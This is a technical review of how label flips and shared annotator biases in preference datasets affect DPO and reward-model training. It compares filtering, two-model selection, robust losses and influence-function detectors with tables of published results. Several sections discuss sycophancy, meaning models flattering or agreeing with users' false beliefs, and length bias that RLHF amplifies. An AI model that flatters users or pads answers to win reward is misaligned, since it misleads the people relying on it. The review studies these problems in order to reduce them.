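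Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, observed this narrowing when they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on the TL;DR summaries. The losses of flipped and unflipped pairs overlapped heavily after one epoch (one pass through the data) and became more alike after a second. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, only about 34% were flipped. With 20% flips, the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries also fell with further training, from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three.

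Scoring labels during a single epoch avoids the problem, because the model scores each label before it has trained on that pair. But scoring them too early doesn't work, because the model in training starts out identical to its frozen copy, which makes DPO's implicit reward zero for every response.

### Filtering between epochs

After each round of training, Liang and colleagues drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, which are the pairs with the lowest label agreement. They also change the loss so that labels that conflict strongly with the model's preferences have less effect on training, whereas in DPO they have more. With this loss, 60% of the TL;DR pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels. To replace the dropped pairs, they have the model write new responses to the same prompts, pair these with the original responses, and label the new ones as rejected.

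They tested the parts separately on Mistral-7B, which they trained on UltraFeedback with added flips. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Changed loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Changed loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Changed loss, filter and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

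This table doesn't support Liang and colleagues' claim that the filter is the most effective part of their method. At 40% flips, the changed loss added 3.7 points and the filter another 1.7. At 20% flips, the filter added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 805 prompts.

The full method did much better on TL;DR, where Llama-2-7B reached a 79.2% win rate with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 35.2% for DPO. But it also led by 22 points with no added flips. Natural label errors may account for some of that lead, as Liang and colleagues suggest. The new pairs also train the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, which could raise its win rate against those responses.

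Other researchers got mixed results with the method. In the experiments for *PLC-DPO*, it won 59.6% of comparisons with DPO after training on UltraFeedback, but only 34.6% on Nectar, another preference dataset, without added flips. The fixed quota is probably part of the reason, because if few labels are wrong, removing a fifth of the pairs mostly removes correct ones. Losing that much data would hardly cause such a large drop by itself, so the replacement pairs or the settings of the rerun may also have contributed.

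### Two reward models that check each other

A model that filters its own training data tends to keep the labels that match its mistakes, and training on them reinforces those mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tried to prevent this by training two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model picks the 70 or 80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts the pairs from largest margin to smallest, so both models learn the easy comparisons first.

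They trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF and measured how often each ranked the pairs in RewardBench, a separate test set, correctly:

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, sorted data, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
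| Two models, unsorted data | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, sorted data | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The model that filtered its own data did worse at every flip rate than the unfiltered model trained on sorted data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model reinforcing its own mistakes. Models that exchanged selections did better than both. Removing random flips can't explain most of the full method's lead over the standard model, because the lead is about as large with no added flips (11 points) as with 40% (10 points). Sorting the data accounts for roughly two thirds of the lead.

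The carefully curated Skywork-Reward dataset gives better evidence. With no added flips, the two-model method led the standard model by only 2.3 points on RewardBench (86.2% against 83.9%). Its lead was 9.4 points with 20% flips and 8.8 points with 40%, as expected if the method removes flipped labels.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well training loss identifies flipped pairs. With 40% of pairs flipped, they flagged the 40% with the highest loss after training. With the two-model method, 83% of the flagged pairs were flipped, compared with 78% for a standard reward model. Dropping the flagged pairs would lower the noise rate from 40% to about 11% and 15%, respectively. An ordinary reward model can therefore identify most random flips even after training on them, at least for the two epochs used here.

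Training two 3-billion-parameter models with this method took 2.6 times the computation of training one, and developers then keep only the better of the two. The pair scored 77.2% on RewardBench, compared with 73.0% for a single 7-billion-parameter model that took slightly less computation to train.

### Reversing labels during training

*PLC-DPO* keeps suspect pairs and adjusts their loss during training, without a second model. It computes each pair's label agreement from DPO's implicit reward, then standardizes it using the running mean and standard deviation of recent pairs. It converts the result into three weights that add up to 1, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. These weights mix the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a term for ties. By default, the method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training and later corrects a pair most strongly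 when one of the three weights dominates.

With 20% random flips in UltraFeedback, the flip weight averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. Its AUC for detecting flips was 0.731, meaning that a random flipped pair had a higher weight than a random unmodified one 73% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, dropping the fifth of pairs with the highest weights would remove about 42% of the flips and lower the noise rate to 14%. On the same assumption, the standard reward model in Zhang and colleagues' test had an AUC of about 0.90.

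The test understates the detector's performance because the AUC includes scores from early in training and because some unmodified pairs already had wrong labels. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a separate reward model contradicted 22.9% of the original labels, and the flip weight predicted these contradictions with an AUC of 0.779. But the running average also makes the method treat too many labels as doubtful, because a label that matches the model's preference can still have a below-average margin.

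Another experiment in *PLC-DPO* shows how much detection depends on the kind of flip. The flips were on "hard pairs", which the paper does not define. The AUC was 0.293 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. At 5%, the method generally rated the flipped labels as more reliable than the others. This could happen if the original labels of the hard pairs differed from the model's predictions, because flipping those labels would make them match.

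The training results compare the method with DPO on the same noisy data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and each figure averages three benchmarks:

| Training data | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | *PLC-DPO* | 50.0% | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Nectar | Liang and colleagues | 25.9% | 56.5% | 69.3% |
| ORPO-mix | *PLC-DPO* | 50.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
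| ORPO-mix | Liang and colleagues | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.7% |

The win rates rise with the flip rate because DPO gets worse, not because noise helps the other methods. The two methods are about equally good once flips are common, but *PLC-DPO* has the advantage of doing no harm when there are few.

A reward model judged these comparisons and may have exaggerated the gains. After training on UltraFeedback without added flips, the method won 76.9% of comparisons with DPO on the 80 Vicuna prompts and 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it won 61.3% on Vicuna and 56.8% on a sample of 200 AlpacaEval prompts.

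Removing parts of the method shows that reversing labels matters more than ignoring them. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 59.0% across four benchmarks. The version closest to filtering, which only reduced the influence of uncertain labels, averaged 53.4%. Without the reversed loss, the average was 51.6%, and without the warm-up and the confidence rule, it was 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO. These runs used UltraFeedback's original labels, so they do not isolate the effect of random flips.

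### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If developers know how often labels are flipped, they can correct for the flips without finding them. Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, does this for a flip rate e. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the DPO loss for a pair as labeled and L(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is:

((1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) − e · L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

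At e = 20%, the method multiplies the loss for the given label by 4/3 and subtracts 1/3 of the loss for the reversed one. Suppose one of five similar pairs is flipped. The four right labels and the flipped one together give the true preference a weight of 4 × 4/3 − 1/3 = 5, and the reversed preference a weight of 4 × (−1/3) + 4/3 = 0. On average, the model trains as if all five labels were right.

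This suits random flips because the correction applies the same e to every pair. It has a price, though. At e = 40%, the factors grow to 3 and −2, so every label has a larger effect and chance differences between batches grow with it. The correction also needs an accurate e. If the true rate is e and the developer assumes ê, the model trains as if the noise rate were:

(e − ê) / (1 − 2ê)

If the true noise rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 10%, the remaining noise is 12.5%. If the assumed rate is 30%, it is −25%. The loss then rewards the model for making the rejected response less likely, and it does so at every margin if the better response always wins in the true preferences.

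Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the flip rate for their filter by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the pairs. This measures how often the new labels differ from the old ones, which is the flip rate only if the new labels are right.

Wang and colleagues use a different correction that tolerates an overestimate. With m for the label agreement, their loss is:

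−log( (exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1) ), where a = e / (1 − e)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label if an annotator first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model and the choice is then flipped at random with probability e. A single label can add at most −log a to the loss, or 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, whereas DPO's loss has no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still leads to the right model if the true flip rate is lower than the assumed one. The proof assumes that the better response always wins in the true preferences. If people really prefer one response 70 to 30 and no labels are flipped, assuming a flip rate of 40% teaches the model that the preference is certain. The model then ranks the pair correctly but doesn't reflect how close the preference was.

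### How well the corrected losses work

Wang and colleagues trained two small models on HH-RLHF and TL;DR and had GPT-5 compare the results with the models before preference training. Each cell gives the win rates with 0, 20 and 40% added flips:

| Model and data | DPO | Robust DPO | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8% | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4% | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6% |
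| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1% | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3% | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2% | 78.8 / 72.9 / 68.1% | 83.4 / 81.2 / 73.0% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5% | 84.3 / 72.4 / 70.2% | 84.6 / 83.0 / 71.3% |

Both corrections recovered much of the performance lost to the flips. With 40% of labels flipped, they beat DPO by 10 to 21 points. They also helped on the original labels, by 14 points for Llama on TL;DR, which suggests they correct some natural errors or train better than DPO for other reasons. The researchers tuned each method's settings, so the table shows how robust DPO performs with a well-chosen e.

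Without such tuning, robust DPO may do much worse. Liang and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B on TL;DR with 40% flips and found it hardly better than DPO, at 52.6% against 49.6%, while their method reached 75.8%. They attribute this to robust DPO's need to know the exact flip rate. *PLC-DPO* also reports poor results for rDPO, the usual abbreviation for robust DPO, but it cites a paper on response length for that method, so the results may be for a different loss.

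Direct comparisons favor filtering, but they come from researchers who proposed a filter. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on three tasks at three flip rates. Their two-model version of DPO averaged a win rate of 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for robust DPO. For reward models trained on Skywork-Reward with 40% flips, the two-model filter scored 69.4% on RewardBench. The robust loss scored 57.9%, which was below the standard model's 60.6%. Wang and colleagues did not test a filter, so no one has compared their loss with a good filter.

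### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Real flip rates usually vary between pairs, so a single e corrects some pairs too much and others too little. Wang and colleagues propose setting their single rate at least as high as the flip rate of the least reliable pair. This works if the rates are similar, but close calls can have flip rates near 50%. At an assumed rate of 45%, the strongest push a label can give is 5% of the strongest in DPO. At 50%, the loss is the same for every answer, so the model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues also offer a version that scales the loss back up, but scaling can't restore information the loss no longer contains.

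In a December 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues instead build each pair's estimated flip probability into the loss and update the estimate as the model trains. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label before accounting for flips, and eᵢ is the pair's flip probability, the label's overall probability is (1 − eᵢ)p + eᵢ(1 − p). When eᵢ is near 50%, the label has almost no influence, much as if a filter had dropped it, while labels on more reliable pairs keep their influence.

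This flexibility again makes it hard to tell a flipped label from a model error. If eᵢ could take any value, training could treat every label that contradicts the model's prediction as flipped and never correct the model's errors. Estimating eᵢ from a few features, such as the margin size, limits this because pairs with similar features must then get similar flip probabilities. But random flips don't depend on those features, so the best estimate is the same eᵢ for every pair, and the method has no advantage over a loss with a single flip rate.

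## Does filtering remove biases that many annotators share?

Filtering rarely removes a shared bias if the scorer was trained on the annotators' labels, because the scorer learns the bias and its predictions match many of the wrong labels. A scorer that wasn't trained on those labels can find the wrong ones, but only to the extent that it doesn't share the bias.

### How a filter can make the data worse

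Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong because annotators like flattery. A reward model trained on these labels has picked up the same taste and endorses 90% of the wrong ones. It endorses only 75% of the right ones, because it misjudges some close calls and contradicts annotators who rightly preferred a blunt answer to a flattering one. A filter on label agreement then keeps 1,800 wrong labels and 6,000 right ones:

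noise rate after filtering = 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 23%

The filter discards 2,200 pairs, but the noise rate rises from 20% to 23% because 2,000 of those pairs had the right label. Many of these correctly labeled pairs could have taught the model to resist flattery. Reversing the 2,200 labels instead would correct 200 errors and create 2,000, raising the noise rate to 38%.

A filter on margin size can remove the wrong labels and still leave the bias. For example, annotators and the scorer might both add half a point to the flattering response when the other response is plain. The label is then wrong when the plain response is better by less than half a point, and the scorer's margin for these pairs is below 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.8, which requires a margin of 1.39, drops all of them. But the filter keeps a pair if the flattering response is better by at least 0.89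 points, while a plain response has to be better by at least 1.89.

If the true differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points, filtering raises the share of pairs that the flattering response wins from 60% to 66%, even though every remaining label is correct. A model that sets its boundary halfway between the two groups will still treat flattery as worth half a point.

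### Why small shared biases matter

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which a fifth of the annotations favor one kind of response by 15 percentage points more than they should. This shifts the overall preference by three percentage points, however many labels there are. If annotators would otherwise split evenly on a pair, the split becomes 53 to 47, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the favored response 0.12 higher. The numbers are illustrative, and there is still no direct evidence for the paper's hypothesis that strain on annotators causes such shifts.

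Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into a large change in behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two responses start equally likely and λ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 points raises the favored response's share from 50% to 77%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They prove that training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if the starting model's agreeing responses receive higher rewards than its correcting ones. With light training, the effect depends on the average rewards, but with heavier training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards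 can be enough. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed behavior in every configuration.

### Testing detectors on length and sycophancy

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's confidence can expose biased labels. To create a length bias, they took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and marked the longer response as preferred in a fifth of them. This reversed 6.56% of all labels.

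For sycophancy, the researchers used another 15,000 pairs from a part of the dataset where they expected more sycophantic responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the label if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one, but by less than 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of labels. In a check on 100 samples, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56, and the two human raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62.

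They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset for four epochs and compared ways of finding the reversed labels. Self-confidence is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label, so it measures label agreement. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty regardless of which response the label favors, so it corresponds to margin size. Two other methods measure how far a pair's internal representation is from those of trusted examples.

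Their own method uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the pair's loss, ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and the matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. The influence is positive if fitting the pair would make the model worse on the validation set. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which they had chosen the less sycophantic response.

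| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Other labels spared, length | Other labels spared, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 | 66% | 49% |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 36% | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 33% | 28% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 28% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.533 | 30% | 23% |

The last two columns give the share of unreversed labels that a detector keeps when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the reversed ones. Based on these figures, filtering by self-confidence at that threshold would lower the rate of length errors from 6.6% to 3.7% but keep only 35% of the pairs. Filtering by influence would lower it to 2.1% and keep 63%. For sycophancy, self-confidence would lower the rate from 4.2% to 2.8% and keep 29% of the pairs, while influence would lower it to 1.7% and keep 48%.

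Self-confidence therefore did better than chance, unlike the scorer in the worked example. One likely reason is that the added length bias affected only a fifth of the pairs, as if one annotator in five judged by length alone. The other labels still gave the reward model some evidence against the bias, which would have been missing if all annotators had judged by length.

The weak result for self-confidence may also have other causes. A reward model can memorize wrong labels of any kind in four epochs, and the study didn't test random flips for comparison. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model's loss identified random flips with an AUC of about 0.90, but that test used two epochs and different models and data. The gap between 0.90 and 0.616 fits the idea that shared biases are harder to detect, but it doesn't measure how much harder.

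For length bias, a rule that uses no model might detect reversed labels better than self-confidence does. All of the reversed labels favor the longer response, as do roughly 60 to 70% of the others, so flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer would give an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70. Sycophancy has no such simple measure, and it was harder to detect with every method.

### Why the validation set matters

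Self-confidence measures the probability that the reward model assigns to a label, while influence measures whether the label moves the model away from a set of trusted examples. Those examples add information that the biased labels lack. When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with pairs in which annotators had chosen the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, because the biased labels looked helpful when measured against those pairs. A mixture of both sets could still detect the bias, though less well.

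The trusted examples also have to resemble the training data. When they were 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses come from other sources, the AUC for length was 0.620, about the same as for self-confidence.

A few well-chosen validation pairs are enough, but someone has to know which bias to look for before choosing them. Detection of length bias stopped improving at about 50 pairs, and detection of sycophancy at about 100. The computation is manageable because the method compresses each pair's gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and computing their influence then took a minute and a half.

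Language-model judges detected fewer errors than influence functions did. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples of unbiased choices and asked which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions detected 5 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o did and 26 points more than Gemini did. For sycophancy, the differences were 15 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

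### From detection to better data

Min and colleagues also searched the original labels for errors. Four people, two of them authors of the paper, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs without seeing the labels:

| Pairs | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
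| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method finds real errors, but many of the labels it flags are right. Reversing all 100 flagged labels for length would correct 47 errors and create 38. The survey also found that a third of the randomly sampled labels in the sycophancy data were already wrong. The AUC in the main experiment counts all unreversed labels as right, so it probably understates how well the detectors work.

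The researchers did not train a model on data filtered by confidence, so their self-confidence results concern only detection. They did retrain reward models after reversing labels that influence functions had flagged. For sycophancy, reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the validation pairs where annotators had chosen the less sycophantic response, but lowered it from 74% to 68% on pairs where they had chosen the more sycophantic one. Accuracy across both sets rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% after training on the original labels. With only 321 pairs, chance could explain much of this. The researchers had also used the first set to decide which labels to reverse, so it was not an independent test.

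Reversing 9.84% of the labels produced a reward model that favored shorter responses almost regardless of whether annotators had chosen them. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% where annotators had chosen the shorter response, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where they had chosen the longer one. The new model therefore scored the shorter response higher in 64% of pairs where annotators had chosen it and 62% where they hadn't. The reward model trained on the original labels had the same problem, with corresponding figures of 59% and 58%.

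### When biased errors behave like random flips

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published simulations in which some labeling errors tied to an irrelevant feature do no more harm than random label flips. They describe each pair of responses by a list of numbers, such as the differences in accuracy, detail or tone. A weighted sum of these numbers determines which response is better, and the model has to recover the weights from labels, some of which are wrong. They measure the model's error as the angle between the true and recovered weights, where 0° is a perfect recovery.

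Label flips were made more likely on pairs with a high value on a feature unrelated to quality. If the features are independent and normally distributed, this value carries no information about which response is better. The flips then reverse labels in both directions equally often, which weakens the learned preference without turning it towards the irrelevant feature.

This stops working if the features are skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. The irrelevant feature can then carry some information about the true preference even if the two have no correlation, and the errors no longer cancel. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary training with two remedies. Trimmed regression drops the pairs whose labels fit the model worst, much like a filter on label agreement. Their own method, RW-DPO, reduces the influence of such labels or reverses them. With skewed features, the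 average angles were:

| Flip rate | Ordinary training | Trimmed regression | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 14.2° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 22.1° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 36.4° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 59.4° | 58.6° |

Training on the correct labels gave an angle of 8.8°. Trimming recovered only about a seventh of the loss at a flip rate of 20%, and made the result slightly worse at 40%. Both methods had also been tuned on correctly labeled examples, which real datasets seldom include.

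Trimming can find wrong labels. When Luo and colleagues instead flipped labels only on pairs with a large true margin, at rates of 5 and 10%, trimming caught 94% of the flips and flagged 0.4% of the other labels. These errors stand out because the remaining clear pairs contradict them.

Both kinds of simulated flips reverse a label whichever response it favors, while an annotator who likes flattery makes mistakes only in favor of the flattering response. Luo and colleagues discuss this harder case without simulating it. Suppose the annotators' weights differ from the true ones by an angle of 36° because they give credit for flattery. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, they mislabel 36/180, or 20%, of the pairs. But their labels fit their own weights, so ordinary training recovers those weights, and few labels contradict them. RW-DPO starts from the result of ordinary training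 and, as Luo and colleagues point out, stays close to it.

A mild bias mostly reverses labels on close calls, where no method can reliably tell a reversed label from an ordinary mistake. The damage is limited because the model learns which qualities to prefer from clear comparisons. But close calls determine how strong the preference is, so if a bias reverses many of them, annotators appear less decisive than they are and the model learns preferences that are too weak.

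### How RW-DPO treats suspect labels

RW-DPO gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1, which plays the same role in the loss as 1 − eᵢ in Xu and colleagues' method. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = 0.5 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 the method trains on the opposite label. The weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction differs from the label by more than a set amount. Most correct labels therefore keep their full weight, but so does every wrong label that matches the model's prediction.

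The method's only test on a language model used random flips. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and compared its responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. With 10, 20 and 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5%. The method from *PLC-DPO* did as well as RW-DPO on average.

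RW-DPO achieved this although it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 20%, dropping the flagged pairs would have lowered the noise rate only to about 17%. If annotators shared a bias, the model would contradict even fewer of the wrong labels.

### How far an outside scorer helps

A scorer that never saw the annotators' labels can still have the same bias. Suppose it endorses 75% of the right labels and makes a certain share of the annotators' errors itself, while its judgment of the other wrong labels is independent. It then endorses 25% of those others by mistake. With 20% wrong labels, filtering gives:

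| Share of the annotators' errors the scorer also makes | Wrong labels kept | Noise rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7.7% |
| Half | 62.5% | 17.2% |
| Two thirds | 75% | 20% |
| 87% | 90% | 23% |
| All | 100% | 25% |

The filter stops helping when the scorer shares two thirds of the annotators' errors. A more accurate scorer could share more of them before the filter starts to do harm.

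Evidence is mixed on whether human annotators share language-model judges' preference for sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes evidence that human annotators systematically reward sycophantic responses. But Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found no such preference in a controlled test. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion and had a language model produce two versions of each answer, one more sycophantic than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half of the time. Reward models chose it about as often, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of cases. People may dislike obvious praise, such as being told they asked an "insightful question", but still reward subtler forms of agreement.

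A filter that uses such a judge could make the labels on these pairs much less accurate. Suppose the plain version is always the right choice, half of the human labels are wrong, and the judge picks the sycophantic version in 80% of pairs, independently of the human label. The judge then agrees with 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, so filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 50% to 80%.

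A preference for lists is a clearer example of a shared bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. In their controlled test, the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices mostly matched the human judges'. If responses with lists are sometimes chosen without being better, a filter based on these models will keep most of the resulting errors.

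Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a scorer, because sharing human biases also raises a scorer's agreement with human labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy can hide the peculiarities of individual judges. Of the four models it compared, only Skywork had no bias towards longer responses. Testing for bias towards a particular feature requires pairs that differ mainly in that feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) builds such tests from human-labeled pairs by changing features that don't affect the quality of the answer. When testing for biases other than length, it excludes pairs whose rejected response is more than twice as long as the chosen one, so that length doesn't distort the result.

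Once developers know the bias, they can also correct the scorer. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected version had the exaggerated feature. Across five biases, this lowered the reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

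## Does filtering remove length-related errors?

Confidence-based filtering probably leaves many length-related errors in the data, because reward models are often most confident when one response is much longer than the other. No published study appears to have removed these errors with an ordinary high-confidence filter and then tested the trained model. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 study of reward models and from newer work on selecting pairs with large margins.

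### When a preference for length is an error

Longer answers are sometimes better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) includes answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning made it wordier. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the original model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails and explained its choice in a long paragraph, so an annotator who prefers the longer answer is right.

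In another example, the models were asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The original model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave much the same reason, added remarks on comfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice. Preferring the longer answer because it looks thorough would be a length-related error.

The value of length also depends on the task. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the summaries' average length was 220 instead of 51, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%. Length may not be the only reason, because dropping the penalty can do other damage. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness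 labels, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often harmless.

### How a length bonus gets past the filter

Suppose the longer of two responses is worse by 0.5 points, but annotators and the scorer both give it 2 extra points for its length. The annotators choose it, and the scorer scores it 1.5 points higher than the other response. This gives a confidence of 0.82, so the wrong label passes a threshold of 0.8. Margin size and label agreement are both 1.5, so the filter keeps the label whichever one it uses.

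Other pairs with the same length bonus fare differently:

| True lead of the longer response | Scorer's lead for it | Annotators choose | Label | Filter at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Longer | Right | Keeps |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Longer | Wrong | Keeps |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | Longer | Wrong | Drops |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | Shorter | Right | Drops |
| −4 | −2 | Shorter | Right | Keeps |

The filter removes some wrong labels. If the true differences follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points, the noise rate falls from 34% to 18%. But the longer response wins in 93% of the remaining pairs, up from 84% before filtering, so a model trained on them still learns the bias, as in the flattery example. The longer response wins less often in real datasets because they contain many pairs of similar length.

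### What reward models are confident about

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. They used 100,000 pairs from Stack, which consists of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational responses written by a language model. The model wrote them under different instructions, such as a request for unhelpful output, and these instructions also determined the labels.

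Always choosing the longer response matches 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These figures don't prove that any labels are wrong, since longer answers may be better on average. No annotator compared the responses in RLCD.

The researchers trained the reward models for five epochs and averaged each pair's label agreement over the last four to find out what the models had learned from these labels. Most pairs averaged close to zero, so the models had learned little from them. Among the other pairs, the more confidently a model agreed with a label, the more often the chosen response was the longer one, and when a model strongly contradicted a label, the chosen response was usually the shorter one.

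With such a scorer, a filter on label agreement favors pairs in which the longer response won and drops many in which the shorter one won, although the dropped pairs could have corrected the bias. A filter on margin size keeps both kinds of pairs but drops those with margins near zero, where length doesn't decide the score. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model's confidence detects deliberately added length errors only a little better than chance.

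Reinforcement learning with these reward models raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the improvement remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The rest came from writing longer responses. DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also lengthened responses on all three datasets, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens.

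### Removing easy pairs

Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small number of easy pairs taught the reward models to rely on length. They therefore used confidence in the opposite way from an ordinary filter, training new reward models on low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. They also tried two changes to the data that do not use confidence. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, followed by the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt:

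| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The next table gives the average response length in tokens, followed by the share of comparisons won against the standard model, with OpenAI models as judges:

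| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| All pairs | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Length balancing | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
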